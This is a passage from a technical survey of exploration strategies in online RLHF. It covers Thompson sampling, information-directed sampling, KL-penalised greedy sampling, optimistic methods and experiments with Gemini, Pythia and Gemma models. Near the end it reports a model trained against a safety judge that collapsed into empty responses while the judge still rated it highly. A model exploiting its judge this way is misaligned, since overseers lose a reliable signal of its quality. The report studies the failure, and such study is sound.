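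Suppose the learner has just compared A with B and is updating the distribution for A's place in the pair. Under a reward function that gives A 0.5, B 0.4 and C 1.0, the best response is C, which improves on B by 0.6. Under one that gives C 0.2 instead, the best response is A, which improves on B by only 0.1. The bonus therefore multiplies the odds of the first function relative to the second by exp(0.5μ), where μ sets the strength of the optimism, even though the comparison gave no evidence about C.

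Li and colleagues prove that the reward regret grows at most in proportion to d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. This is the best possible worst-case rate for this problem, and it doesn't depend on the number of responses. The proof assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the prior is reasonably smooth. The bound is of little use until T is well above d². With 1,000 features and a million rounds, for example, d√T is as large as the number of rounds. The algorithm did much better than four earlier ones in simulations, but these used synthetic data.

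### Using the previous policy as the opponent

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, draw only one new reward function per round. The learner computes the best policy under that draw and compares it with the policy from the previous round. In the running example, if the learner chose A last time and C is best under the new draw, it compares C with A. Once C is best under every draw, it compares C with C and the regret stops growing. Each policy appears once as the new one and once as the old one, so the total regret is about twice that of the new policies alone.

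Their setting also covers tasks with several steps, such as conversations. The rater then compares two complete sequences. The regret bound is proportional to H√(dT), apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. H is the number of steps, and d is the Bellman eluder dimension, which measures how often the learner's predictions can still be wrong after it has seen similar data. The bound applies to regret averaged over the learner's prior.

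The assumptions are strong. The learner's class of value functions must contain the true one, be closed under a one-step planning calculation, and include every average the posterior might produce. Feng and Fu show that linear functions meet this last requirement without becoming much more complex. For an arbitrary finite class, though, their argument allows for 2^T possible posteriors after T comparisons, so the bound may grow in proportion to T and guarantee nothing.

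The bound also grows with κ, which is one over the smallest slope of the choice formula. The paper gives κ = 2 for Bradley–Terry, but κ must be at least 4 because the slope of that curve is never above 1/4. As with the interface that turns comparisons into rewards, the guarantee gets much weaker when rewards add up over many steps, because κ rises from about 5 for a single response to about 22,000 for ten steps.

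### Top-two sampling and warm starts

All these bounds concern cumulative regret. For simple regret, comparing C with itself wastes money because the result provides no information. If C already has a 95% chance of being the best response, two independent draws would both pick C in about 90% of rounds, so only about one comparison in ten would be informative.

Top-two Thompson sampling was designed to avoid the same problem in ordinary bandits, where the learner pulls the arm that looks best almost every time and rarely tests the next-best one. It sometimes draws again until a different arm comes out best, then pulls that arm. Forcing the two responses in a duel to differ has the same effect. PSPL, presented at AISTATS 2026, applies the top-two approach to preference learning and is designed for low simple regret.

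Starting with old comparisons can also reduce the number of new ones needed. The method warmPref-PS uses a set of offline preferences to update the learner's prior before making new comparisons by posterior sampling. Suppose C won 12 of 20 old comparisons with A. If the learner treats A's reward as known, its estimate of C's reward rises from 0.2 to about 0.79, and the standard deviation of that estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.41. The probability that C is the best response rises from 0.37 to about 0.74.

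This depends on how reliable the old raters were. If they responded only half as strongly to differences in reward as Bradley–Terry assumes, the same 12 wins would give C a probability of about 0.67. A learner that didn't account for this would start with too narrow a posterior, which would make Thompson sampling explore less.

### When asking costs something

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe a "bandit alignment problem" in which Thompson sampling fails completely. Each arm produces an outcome of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability, and a person has an unknown preference between the two outcomes for that arm. The learner sees the outcome but never the reward, which depends on the preference. It can learn about the preference only by asking the person about that arm, and each question has a reward of −1.

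Asking a question is never the best action, because asking carries a penalty and pulling any arm has an expected reward of at least zero. A learner that uses Thompson sampling therefore never asks. It learns how often each arm produces a 1 but not whether the person wants a 1, so it keeps picking arms uniformly at random. With 16 arms, it loses about 0.3 per round forever. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, since asking would still earn less in itself than pulling an arm.

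Plain Thompson sampling fails at duels for the same reason, because an informative pair is never the best pair to show. In standard preference training, the company also decides in advance how many comparisons to buy, and the algorithm only chooses which ones. The alignment problem matters more for a system that must decide during use whether to interrupt someone with a question.

Collecting data first and then only exploiting it, as in one round of RLHF, doesn't solve the problem either. However long the first phase is, it may end with the wrong arm ranked first, and the expected regret from that possibility grows in proportion to T. Collecting more data at fixed intervals also adds a fixed average regret per round.

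Jeon and Van Roy use information-directed sampling instead. In each round, the learner calculates the expected regret and expected information gain of its possible actions. It then chooses the action, or random mixture of two actions, with the lowest information ratio. It can therefore accept the regret of asking a question when the answer is informative enough, and it asks less often as it learns.

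They prove that its regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that the bound for 16 arms and a million rounds is over nine million, more than the regret could be. Their experiment is better evidence, because regret averaged over ten random problems with 16 arms grew roughly like √T, while two learners that stopped exploring after 3,200 or 16,000 rounds still had regret growing in proportion to T. The experiment is a small simulation, and its questions are about single arms rather than pairs.

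The same rule can choose a pair in the running example. With reward regret and information about which response is best, the ratio is about 3 for A and C, 4 for B and C, and over 100 for A and B, so information-directed sampling picks A and C. Like infomax, it tests C, but it also takes into account that A is probably a better response than B to show alongside C. However, it requires more computation. With 100 candidates, the learner would have to estimate regret and information for 4,950 pairs, while double Thompson sampling usually needs only a few draws.

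## Does the penalty for leaving the starting model make deliberate exploration unnecessary?

In theory, a strong penalty makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. A learner that always follows its highest estimate can miss C forever if there is no penalty. A KL penalty makes the best policy for any estimate random, so the learner still writes C some of the time and gathers data about it. As the penalty weakens, C becomes rarer, and eventually the learner again needs to explore deliberately to test it.

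### The best policy under the penalty

For one prompt, the regularised value of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − (1/η) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals (1/η) · log exp(η·r(y)), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −(1/η) · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(η·r(y))) )

The products π_ref(y)·exp(η·r(y)) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

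π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(η·r(y)) / Z

Substituting this into the previous line gives

J(π) = (1/η) · log Z − (1/η) · KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique best policy. Any other policy π has a regularised regret of KL(π, π*)/η.

If a reference model writes A, B and C equally often, η = 2, and the true rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0, the best policy writes A 22% of the time, B 18% and C 60%. A learner that instead uses its estimates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 writes A 42% of the time, B 35% and C 23%, with a regularised regret of about 0.14 per round. Leaving the reference model unchanged would give a regret of 0.07, so at first the learner does worse by acting on its estimates.

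### Two meanings of "posterior"

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(η·r) as the likelihood. Korbak and co-authors therefore describe RLHF with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, in which training updates the reference model on evidence about which responses are good.

This posterior is a distribution over responses, whereas Thompson sampling draws from a posterior over reward functions, which represents the learner's uncertainty about the rewards. If the learner knew all three rewards exactly, Thompson sampling would always choose C, but π* would produce C only 60% of the time at η = 2.

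The two also respond differently to uncertainty. Thompson sampling picks C 37% of the time because C's reward has a standard deviation of 1.0. If the standard deviation fell to 0.01 and the mean stayed at 0.2, Thompson sampling would almost never pick C. The policy computed from the estimates would write C 23% of the time in both cases.

### Why greedy sampling explores

Greedy sampling draws responses from the KL-penalised optimal policy for the current estimates, with no exploration bonus. With a uniform reference model, this is Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1/η. Boltzmann exploration normally wastes comparisons on responses already known to be mediocre. Under a KL penalty, however, the optimal policy also produces mediocre responses, so drawing them at the same rate as that policy adds no regularised regret.

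Wu and colleagues base their analysis on a limit to how far such policies can move from the reference model. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function keeps each response's probability between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its value under the reference model. At η = 2, C's probability can't fall below 0.045, however wrong the estimates are, so C should appear at least 45 times in 1,000 draws. At η = 20, the minimum is only about one appearance in 1.5 billion draws.

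With the learner's actual estimates and η = 20, the policy chooses C with probability about 0.002, and the regularised regret is about 0.49 per round. If the learner draws both responses from this policy, it compares C with another response about once in 230 rounds.

The result of that one comparison can greatly affect how soon C is compared again. Suppose C is compared with A, whose reward is again treated as known. A win raises C's estimated reward to 0.66 and its probability to 0.96. A loss, which has a 38% chance, lowers C's estimated reward to −0.14 and its probability to about two in a million, so the next comparison involving C is about 200,000 rounds away on average. At η = 2, the same loss would reduce C's probability only from 0.23 to 0.13, and the learner would soon test it again.

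### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse also explores by drawing the second response in each comparison from the reference model. It draws the first from the greedy policy. After each comparison, it refits the reward function by maximum likelihood and computes a new policy.

In the running example at η = 20, this raises the share of rounds that compare C with another response from 0.4% to 33%. Nearly all the exploration comes from the second response, which the regularised regret doesn't count. But if users read that response, it adds about 0.18 to the reward regret of each pair for as long as the process runs, because the reference model's average reward is 0.63.

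For this algorithm, Wu and colleagues prove that the regularised regret over T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most proportional to

exp(η) · d · log(N·T/δ)

Here N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one, and d is the eluder dimension. A bound of the same form also holds for the general preference model, where N and d refer to preference functions instead. The best earlier result for that model implied regret proportional to √T.

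The eluder dimension measures how often a new comparison can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Take two candidate reward functions, and let D be the difference between the reward gaps they predict for a pair of responses. The uncertainty of the pair in round t is the largest value, over all such pairs of functions, of

|D_t| / √( λ + D_1² + … + D_(t−1)² )

where λ is a small positive constant. It is high if two functions that nearly agree on everything the learner has seen disagree about the new pair. After many comparisons of A with B, for example, the candidates agree about A and B but may still disagree about C. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum, over any sequence of T rounds, of the squared uncertainties, with each one capped at 1. For K unrelated responses whose rewards the learner observes directly, it is on the order of K·log T, or about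 1,400 for 100 responses and a million rounds. It can be far larger for a rich class of functions.

In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension. They analyse the same algorithm and obtain a bound proportional to

η · exp(2η) · log T · log(N·T/δ)

The proof is easiest to follow when the learner observes rewards. It starts from the earlier result that the regret of a round is at most η times an average squared error. With high probability, the current estimate's average squared error under each past policy, summed over all past rounds, is at most 72·log(2NT³/δ). The estimate is therefore accurate, on average, for the responses the learner drew in those rounds.

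With the penalty, this is enough to control the error on the responses that matter now. The probabilities that two policies of this kind give to any response differ by at most a factor of exp(2η), so the learner must already have had a reasonable chance of drawing any response that matters now. The squared error in round t is then at most exp(2η)·72·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1), and summing this over all rounds gives the factor log T. The argument would fail without a penalty, because every past policy might have given C a probability of zero.

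The two bounds depend on η in the same way, even though one is stated with exp(2η) and the other with exp(η). Wu and colleagues focus on how regret grows with T, and their stated bound omits part of the dependence on η. Wang and colleagues traced the full proof and found a factor of η·exp(2η) there too. The improvement is that log T replaces d, though the bound still depends, through log N, on how many reward functions the learner considers.

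The same reasoning covers training on one fixed batch of comparisons. If the reference model writes both responses in every pair, Wu and colleagues need at most

6η · exp(2η + 1) · log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons to bring the regularised regret of the resulting policy down to ε. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.01, that is about 119,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 2. Without a penalty, the number would grow in proportion to 1/ε² rather than 1/ε.

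### When the penalty is weak

The alternative to greedy sampling is optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any response that the learner is unsure about. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a simple version for K unrelated responses whose rewards the learner observes with some noise. The optimistic estimate for a response is its average observed reward plus

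√( 2·log(T·K/δ) / n )

where n is the number of times the learner has tried it. The algorithm limits this estimate to between 0 and 1, then draws from the best KL-penalised policy for the optimistic estimates.

Suppose the learner has tried A and B 1,000 times each and never tried C, with a million rounds planned and δ = 0.05. A and B each get a bonus of about 0.19, which brings their estimates to 0.69 and 0.59. C's estimate is set to the maximum of 1. At η = 20, the learner then draws C 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% under greedy sampling with the running example's estimates.

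Ji and colleagues prove that the regularised regret of this algorithm is at most proportional to ηK(log T)², apart from smaller logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better than about ηK log T in the worst case. Under a strong penalty, each response keeps a probability of about 1/K, so an error of Δ in its estimated reward adds about ηΔ²/K to the regret per round. After t rounds, the learner can't reliably detect errors smaller than √(K/t). If half the responses have errors of that size, the regret in round t is around ηK/t, which adds up to about ηK log T over T rounds.

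These bounds hold while η is below √(T/K), which is 577 for three responses and a million rounds. Above that, the penalty hardly matters, and regret grows like √(KT), as it does in an ordinary bandit.

Wang and colleagues also design optimistic algorithms for comparisons. Their bound for the Bradley–Terry model is the smaller of η·d and √(d·T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows how the bounds that grow logarithmically in T depend on the strength of the penalty.

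| Bound | Factor | η = 1 | η = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, as Wu and colleagues state it | exp(η) | 2.7 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Greedy, Bradley–Terry, Wang and colleagues | η·exp(2η) | 7.4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Greedy, general preferences, Wang and colleagues | η·exp(3η) | 20 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Optimistic, Wang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues | η | 1 | 20 |

At η = 1, greedy sampling loses little. For K unrelated responses with observed rewards, log N is on the order of K·log T, so the greedy bound is exp(2η), or 7.4, times the optimistic bound of Ji and colleagues. At η = 20, the greedy bound is 10¹⁸, which is useless for any realistic run because these policies can't lose more than 2 per round when rewards are between 0 and 1.

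The greedy bound is lower than the optimistic one when exp(2η)·log T is less than the eluder dimension d. Over a million rounds, the two bounds cross at η ≈ 2.1 if d is 1,000, and at only about 5.6 if d is a million. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best penalty weights reported for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to η between 50 and 100. The comparison is rough because InstructGPT's rewards were not confined to between 0 and 1, but it suggests that practical penalties can be much weaker than those for which greedy sampling has a useful guarantee.

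A weak guarantee doesn't prove that the algorithm performs badly, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. If the reference model often writes the best response, the learner can draw the second response from it and avoid the long wait for C. But if the reference model writes C once in 10,000 responses and splits the rest equally between A and B, the learner would need around 10,000 rounds to see C once. At η = 20, the best policy would write C about 80% of the time, so the learner would lose about 0.08 per round in the meantime.

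Both groups ran small simulations. Wu and colleagues used six responses and η = 1, and found that greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism as the rounds went on. Wang and colleagues varied η from 0.5 to 2,000 in a problem with three contexts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when η was small or moderate, and optimism eventually overtook it. Their learner observed rewards and drew only one response per round, so it had no second response from the reference model to help it explore.

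### Optimism in language-model training

A table of counts is enough to calculate the bonus for three fixed responses, but calculating one for every possible response to a prompt is much harder. Several methods therefore build optimism into the training loss. Li and Yan discuss three: VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation), XPO (exploratory preference optimisation) and SELM (self-exploring language models).

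VPO chooses the reward function that maximises the log-likelihood of the comparisons plus α·J*(r), where J*(r) is the highest regularised value that any policy could reach if r were true. If two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, VPO chooses the one that allows a higher value. Only comparisons can then provide evidence against a high reward, as in Feel-Good Thompson sampling.

One problem with this bonus is that adding 10 to every reward would raise J*(r) by 10 without changing any prediction. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proves that under a KL penalty a bonus of this kind has no effect on the resulting policies. We can see why from the algebra above. The highest value is log Z/η, and if we read the rewards off a policy as DPO does, with the constant set to zero, then Z = 1 and the bonus is zero for every policy.

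Their result applies to a bonus with no baseline. In Li and Yan's description of VPO, J* also subtracts the average reward of a fixed calibration policy, so adding a constant to the reward no longer raises J*. The bonus then shifts probability from responses that the calibration policy generates to other responses. Li, Oh and Li propose a different fix. They make the bonus depend directly on the reference model's probabilities, so it favours responses that the reference model rarely generates.

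They also report that, according to XPO's developers, relying only on a policy's own randomness can require a number of samples exponential in η. That reliance also causes the 200,000-round wait for C.

Optimism alone doesn't solve this problem, because the learner also has to choose what to compare an uncertain response with. Li and Yan prove this for VPO using an example with one good response, which has a reward of 1, and two bad ones, which have rewards of 0. The reference model writes all three equally often, and the calibration policy writes the good one more than half the time.

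VPO draws both responses from its current policy, and in the first round there is a 4/9 chance that both are bad. That comparison gives no information about how the bad responses rank against the good one. Because VPO is optimistic about this gap, it rates both bad responses as highly as possible relative to the good one, whose probability falls to exp(−η) or less. VPO then keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other, which can't correct the error. With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%, it loses at least 0.5 per round for exp(η)/2 rounds. At η = 20, that is about 240 million rounds.

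An obvious change is to draw the second response from the calibration policy. Li and Yan regard XPO and SELM as doing this, with the reference model as the calibration policy. They construct a problem where the reference model nearly always writes a terrible response. Each of the two good responses almost always beats it, so the comparisons provide little information about which of the two is better. With probability at least 1/64, the learner loses at least 0.01 per round for a number of rounds that can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

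This second result is less relevant when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The example needs a wider range because its two good responses differ in reward by 2, and with rewards between 0 and 1, no response beats another almost every time. Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm also compares its choice with a response from the reference model and might have a similar weakness, but the proof covers only methods with a positive bonus.

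Li and Yan's own algorithm drops the fixed calibration policy and compares a response from the learner's latest policy with one from the policy before it. Both policies improve as the learner does, so the comparisons stay informative. Feng and Fu's version of Thompson sampling also pairs successive policies, as does the optimistic algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), which covers penalties besides KL.

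For a fixed list of responses and a single prompt, Li and Yan prove that regularised regret over T rounds grows at most like T^((1 + η)/(1 + 2η)), with no factor exponential in η or in the range of rewards. The exponent is 2/3 at η = 1 and about 0.51 at η = 20, so the bounds over a million rounds are about 10,000 and 1,200, ignoring constants. Under a strong penalty, this growth is much faster than the logarithmic growth of greedy sampling, so the algorithm is mainly useful when the penalty is weak. The later optimistic algorithm of Wang and colleagues achieves logarithmic growth with a factor of only η for rewards between 0 and 1, but it has to compute an explicit bonus.

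### Judging only the top-ranked response

Wu, Wang, and Li and Yan all study how much regularised value a learner loses when it sees only comparisons. Ji and colleagues use the same measure for a learner that sees rewards. None of these results shows that ordinary reward regret is low, because even the policy with the highest regularised value has an ordinary reward regret of 0.22 per round at η = 2.

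*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) instead measures temperature-zero regret, which is the shortfall in reward of the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. This is the simple regret of that response, and the cumulative version sums it over all rounds. The learner still samples responses at random for the comparisons, but the regret excludes them.

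In the running example, the learner initially ranks A first, so the temperature-zero regret is 0.5 per round. It falls to zero once C's estimate rises above A's. If the estimates were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the learner would already rank C first, but at η = 2 it would still have a regularised regret of 0.02 per round because it would write C only 45% of the time instead of 60%. Temperature-zero regret suits a company that will use the reward model to pick the best of many candidates, since the policy's exact probabilities then matter less.

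Kang proves that the expected cumulative temperature-zero regret of greedy sampling stays below a fixed limit however long training runs. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Kang draws all the responses in a comparison from the current policy, so the result doesn't depend on extra exploration from the reference model. The penalty guarantees every response some minimum share of the comparisons, and the probability that the learner ranks the wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite, which keeps the total regret bounded.

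That total can be very large when the penalty is weak (large η). For pairs of responses, the limit contains a factor of exp(8ηB), where B is the largest absolute value of any reward after subtracting the reference model's average. With B = 1, the factor is about 3,000 at η = 1 and about 3 × 10^69 at η = 20. The result therefore doesn't remove the need for exploration under a weak penalty either.

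The proof also assumes that every reward function the learner considers has a single best response to practically every prompt, and that this response beats the next best by at least a fixed margin. The running example doesn't meet this assumption, because its beliefs allow C's reward to be arbitrarily close to A's. The assumption is also strong for real prompts, where two good answers may differ by only a few words.

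Kang's simulation used six responses and values of η from 1 to 3. Regret at temperature zero fell almost to zero before round 100 of 200. Kang searched through problems for one with a clear winner in every context and accepted the 47th. In that problem, the best response led the second best by 1.9 on average, enough to win 87% of comparisons under Bradley–Terry, whereas C beats A only 62% of the time.

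## What have experiments with language models found?

When the KL penalty is weak, a learner may in theory wait a very long time for a response like C unless it explores deliberately. In most experiments that tested deliberate exploration with language models, it reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to ten. However, the best rule for choosing comparisons differed between studies, and every study used a computer model instead of human raters.

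### Choosing comparisons for a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four ways of choosing which two of Gemini Nano's responses to compare. Passive querying, the usual practice, uses two responses sampled directly from the model. Boltzmann exploration, infomax and double Thompson sampling each choose two from 100 candidates. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset of requests for help. The simulated rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data published by Anthropic.

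To test a learner, the researchers used its reward model to pick the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 held-out prompts. The simulator then gave the probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The learner's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The published curves average five runs with different random seeds.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. It needed only about 3,000 comparisons to match what passive querying achieved with 30,000. This saving seemed to grow with the amount of data, though the researchers say their plots are not conclusive on this. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

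The set-up may exaggerate the saving, because every learner trained only on its latest 3,200 comparisons. When double Thompson sampling matched the passive learner, it had discarded almost none of its data, while the passive learner had discarded nearly 90%. The discarded comparisons had already influenced the passive learner's weights, but it might have done better if it had kept training on them.

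The researchers tuned each rule's training settings separately, which makes the comparison fairer. They also tried much wider networks for the reward model without an ensemble and found no substantial improvement, so the ensemble's advantage probably didn't come just from having more parameters. The benefit of adding members to the ensemble levelled off at about ten.

The advantage of double Thompson sampling can come from distinguishing between responses of similar quality. For the prompt on which Boltzmann exploration kept ranking the worse response first, the simulator's 57.5% preference for the better one corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.30, compared with 0.5 between C and A.

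All four win-rate curves eventually flattened. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their small reward models. The learner was also limited to choosing among responses written by Gemini Nano, which never changed.

### Training the language model as well

Liu and colleagues removed that second limit with a method called SEA (sample-efficient alignment), which updates the language model as comparisons arrive. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts, using models from the open Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and allowing up to 50,000 comparisons.

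For each post, the current language model writes 20 candidate summaries. SEA chooses the first response by Thompson sampling, using an ensemble of 20 small networks. The second response is the candidate whose probability of losing to the first varies most across the ensemble. In the running example, if the first response is A or B, the second is C. If the first is C, the second is B, by a narrow margin over A. C therefore appears in every comparison, compared with about 78% of them under double Thompson sampling.

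SEA also trains the language model on some comparisons that the rater never sees. After the first 1,000 comparisons, randomly chosen members of the ensemble label about 30% of the training pairs. This encourages the language model to keep writing responses that at least one member rates highly, so that Thompson sampling can choose from them.

The researchers trained the language model directly on pairs using three losses. These were DPO, IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the log probabilities of the winner and the loser relative to the reference model, and SLiC, which stops widening that gap once it is large enough. With all three losses and at all three model sizes, SEA did better than passive online training, which did better than training on a fixed dataset. With DPO, SEA reached the same win rates as passive online training using one-half to one-fifth as many comparisons. The results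 come from three runs of each experiment.

Two rival methods lost their advantage over passive training as the models grew. Active preference learning (APL), which selects pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by DPO, learned much faster than passive training at 1 billion parameters but about equally fast at 6.9 billion. XPO, which builds optimism into the loss, ended slightly ahead of passive training at the smallest size but behind it at the two larger sizes.

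At the 1-billion-parameter size, Liu and colleagues also switched parts of SEA on and off. Using the ensemble to choose pairs raised the win rate, and so did adding the ensemble's own labels. A version that kept the language model fixed, as in the Gemini Nano experiments, stopped improving once its reward model had settled.

#### Two measures, two winners

Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules within the same system: double Thompson sampling, SEA's rule, and a rule that picked the pair with the most uncertain difference in reward, which is nearly the same as infomax. They scored each rule on the responses it showed the rater during training, which matters when the raters are live users, and on the responses of the trained model, which matters when the raters are paid annotators.

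Double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best responses, and the uncertainty rule showed the worst. The trained model learned fastest with SEA's rule, followed by the uncertainty rule, and slowest with double Thompson sampling. This reverses the result with Gemini Nano, where double Thompson sampling ended well ahead of infomax. Liu and colleagues suggest that double Thompson sampling tends to compare two similarly good responses. The reward model learns less from such a pair, and the language model gets a weaker training signal.

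In most of these experiments, the rater was a reward model with 8 billion parameters that always chose the response it scored higher, which made it unusually reliable. It would pick A over B every time, instead of 52.5% of the time, so one comparison would be enough to rank them. The savings might be different with noisier raters.

In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini judge directly which response was better. The results varied more, but SEA still learned fastest and finished highest. XPO and APL swapped places, with XPO finishing ahead of passive training and APL behind it.

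### Separating online updates from uncertainty

Asghari and colleagues tested similar ideas on a larger model and a wider range of tasks. They compared four methods, training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the choices.

- Offline training collects all its comparisons on responses from the starting model, then fits a reward model and trains the policy once.
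- Periodic training stops after every 25,600 comparisons, retrains both models from scratch on all the data so far, and uses the new policy to write the next responses.
- Online training makes a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons. The rater compares a random two of the policy's sixteen candidates.
- Information-directed exploration is the same as online training except that it compares the pair whose result is most uncertain across a 100-member ensemble.

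Despite its name, the last method is a form of infomax. Unlike Jeon and Van Roy's information-directed sampling, it doesn't weigh information against regret.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from training online, on the policy's latest responses, and part came from choosing pairs by uncertainty. Each change raised the win rate substantially. Information-directed exploration also replaced the reward model's simple output layer with a small network, but this change alone did not help the other methods.

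A separate reward model also seems to help. Without one, Asghari and colleagues updated the policy online directly from the comparisons, which worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method. The reward model probably helps partly because it can score responses nobody has labelled. After each batch of 64 comparisons, their online method also trains the policy on 64 new prompts, using only the reward model's scores.

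The paper's much larger claim, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n comparisons, with separate values of a and b for each method. The curves predict that information-directed exploration with one million comparisons would match offline training with one billion. For the saving to grow from 10 to 1,000 in this way, b must be roughly twice as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times as much data as the experiment used.

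The formula assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. Under Bradley–Terry, this would require the average reward gap over the starting model to grow without limit. The win rates with Gemini Nano flattened instead. A policy that keeps learning may avoid this plateau, but the experiment can't show whether it would keep improving for another 800,000 comparisons. The researchers say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

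### When online training collapses

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online methods improve for a while and then get much worse, which they call "tanking". They could limit the damage by going back to an earlier version of the policy or by lowering the learning rate, but both gave worse results than a small change to the training signal. For a response y compared with y′, the new signal is

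P(y beats y′) − 1/2 + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. A positive signal makes y more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Another term keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions.

Suppose the reward model predicts that C beats A 62% of the time. Without the nudge, C's signal is 0.12 and A's is −0.12. With a nudge of ε = 0.02, the signals become 0.14 and −0.10. The nudge barely affects which response the training favours, but it slightly raises the probability of whatever the model tends to write. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't establish why. One possible reason is that making a bad response less likely shifts probability to other text, which may be even worse.

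A collapse in a model's responses is harder to notice when the judge scores them highly. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained a Gemma model with two billion parameters to avoid harmful answers, using a safety reward model as the judge. At the start, its responses averaged 206 characters. After 200 training steps, ten of the sixteen responses they checked were empty, and from step 500 onwards all of them were. The judge still rated the trained model above the starting model more than 70% of the time, probably because an empty response contains nothing harmful.

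Tanking lowers the win rate, but the win rate rose during this collapse. The other online experiments also used the same judge to train the model and to calculate its main win rate, so a similar failure could go unnoticed. Oh and colleagues caught the collapse because they read the responses and ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Why did infomax replace Thompson sampling?

Google DeepMind ran both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, and several researchers worked on both. In 2024 double Thompson sampling clearly beat infomax, but in 2026 the team used a form of infomax and did not report comparing it with Thompson sampling. The change is therefore not evidence that infomax is the better rule, although there are reasons it might suit the newer system.

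In 2024 infomax chose from 100 responses by a fixed model, whereas in 2026 it chose from sixteen by a model that kept improving. The 2024 researchers suspected that infomax wasted comparisons on responses already known to be bad. An improving model should write fewer bad responses over time, which would reduce this waste.

The reward model was also used differently. In 2024 it only had to find the best of 100 candidates, so accurate scores for poor ones were of little use. In 2026 it was used to train the policy, partly on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Errors at the bottom of the ranking can then affect training, so infomax's tendency to gather information about poor responses is less of a drawback.

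The test by Liu and colleagues gives some support to this explanation, because their uncertainty rule beat double Thompson sampling when the language model was learning too. But their mixture of the two rules did better than either, and Asghari and colleagues didn't test anything similar.

### Comparing good responses with bad ones

If similar responses give a weak training signal, choosing pairs that differ greatly in quality may help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea against infomax, double Thompson sampling and several rules that don't use reward estimates. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote a response, so the candidates varied far more than responses from a single model would. A large language model acted as the rater.

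They proposed two new rules. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the best response under one draw from the posterior and the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in reward. In the running example, if each reward can lie within one standard deviation of its mean, A could be as high as 0.6 and C as low as −0.8. That gap of 1.4 is the largest available, so DeltaUCB compares A with C. It tests C because C might be very bad, whereas Thompson sampling does so for the chance that C is very good.

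Melikidze and colleagues found that both new rules produced better training data than the standard duelling bandit rules, whether the data was used to train a reward model or to fine-tune a language model. The new rules matched or beat earlier methods of building such datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

This is a different goal from finding the best response. If the goal were only to choose which response to adopt, a learner that had identified C as the best and B as the worst would gain little by comparing them again. The pair can still be useful for training a language model, because it shows clearly what to write more of and what to avoid. A rule with low regret would rarely show B.

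### When random pairs do just as well

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty without a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own gradients as features, much as the neural duelling bandit method of Verma and colleagues does. In each round, the language model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs, and the learner selects 50 of them for labelling. A reward model trained on human choices supplies the labels.

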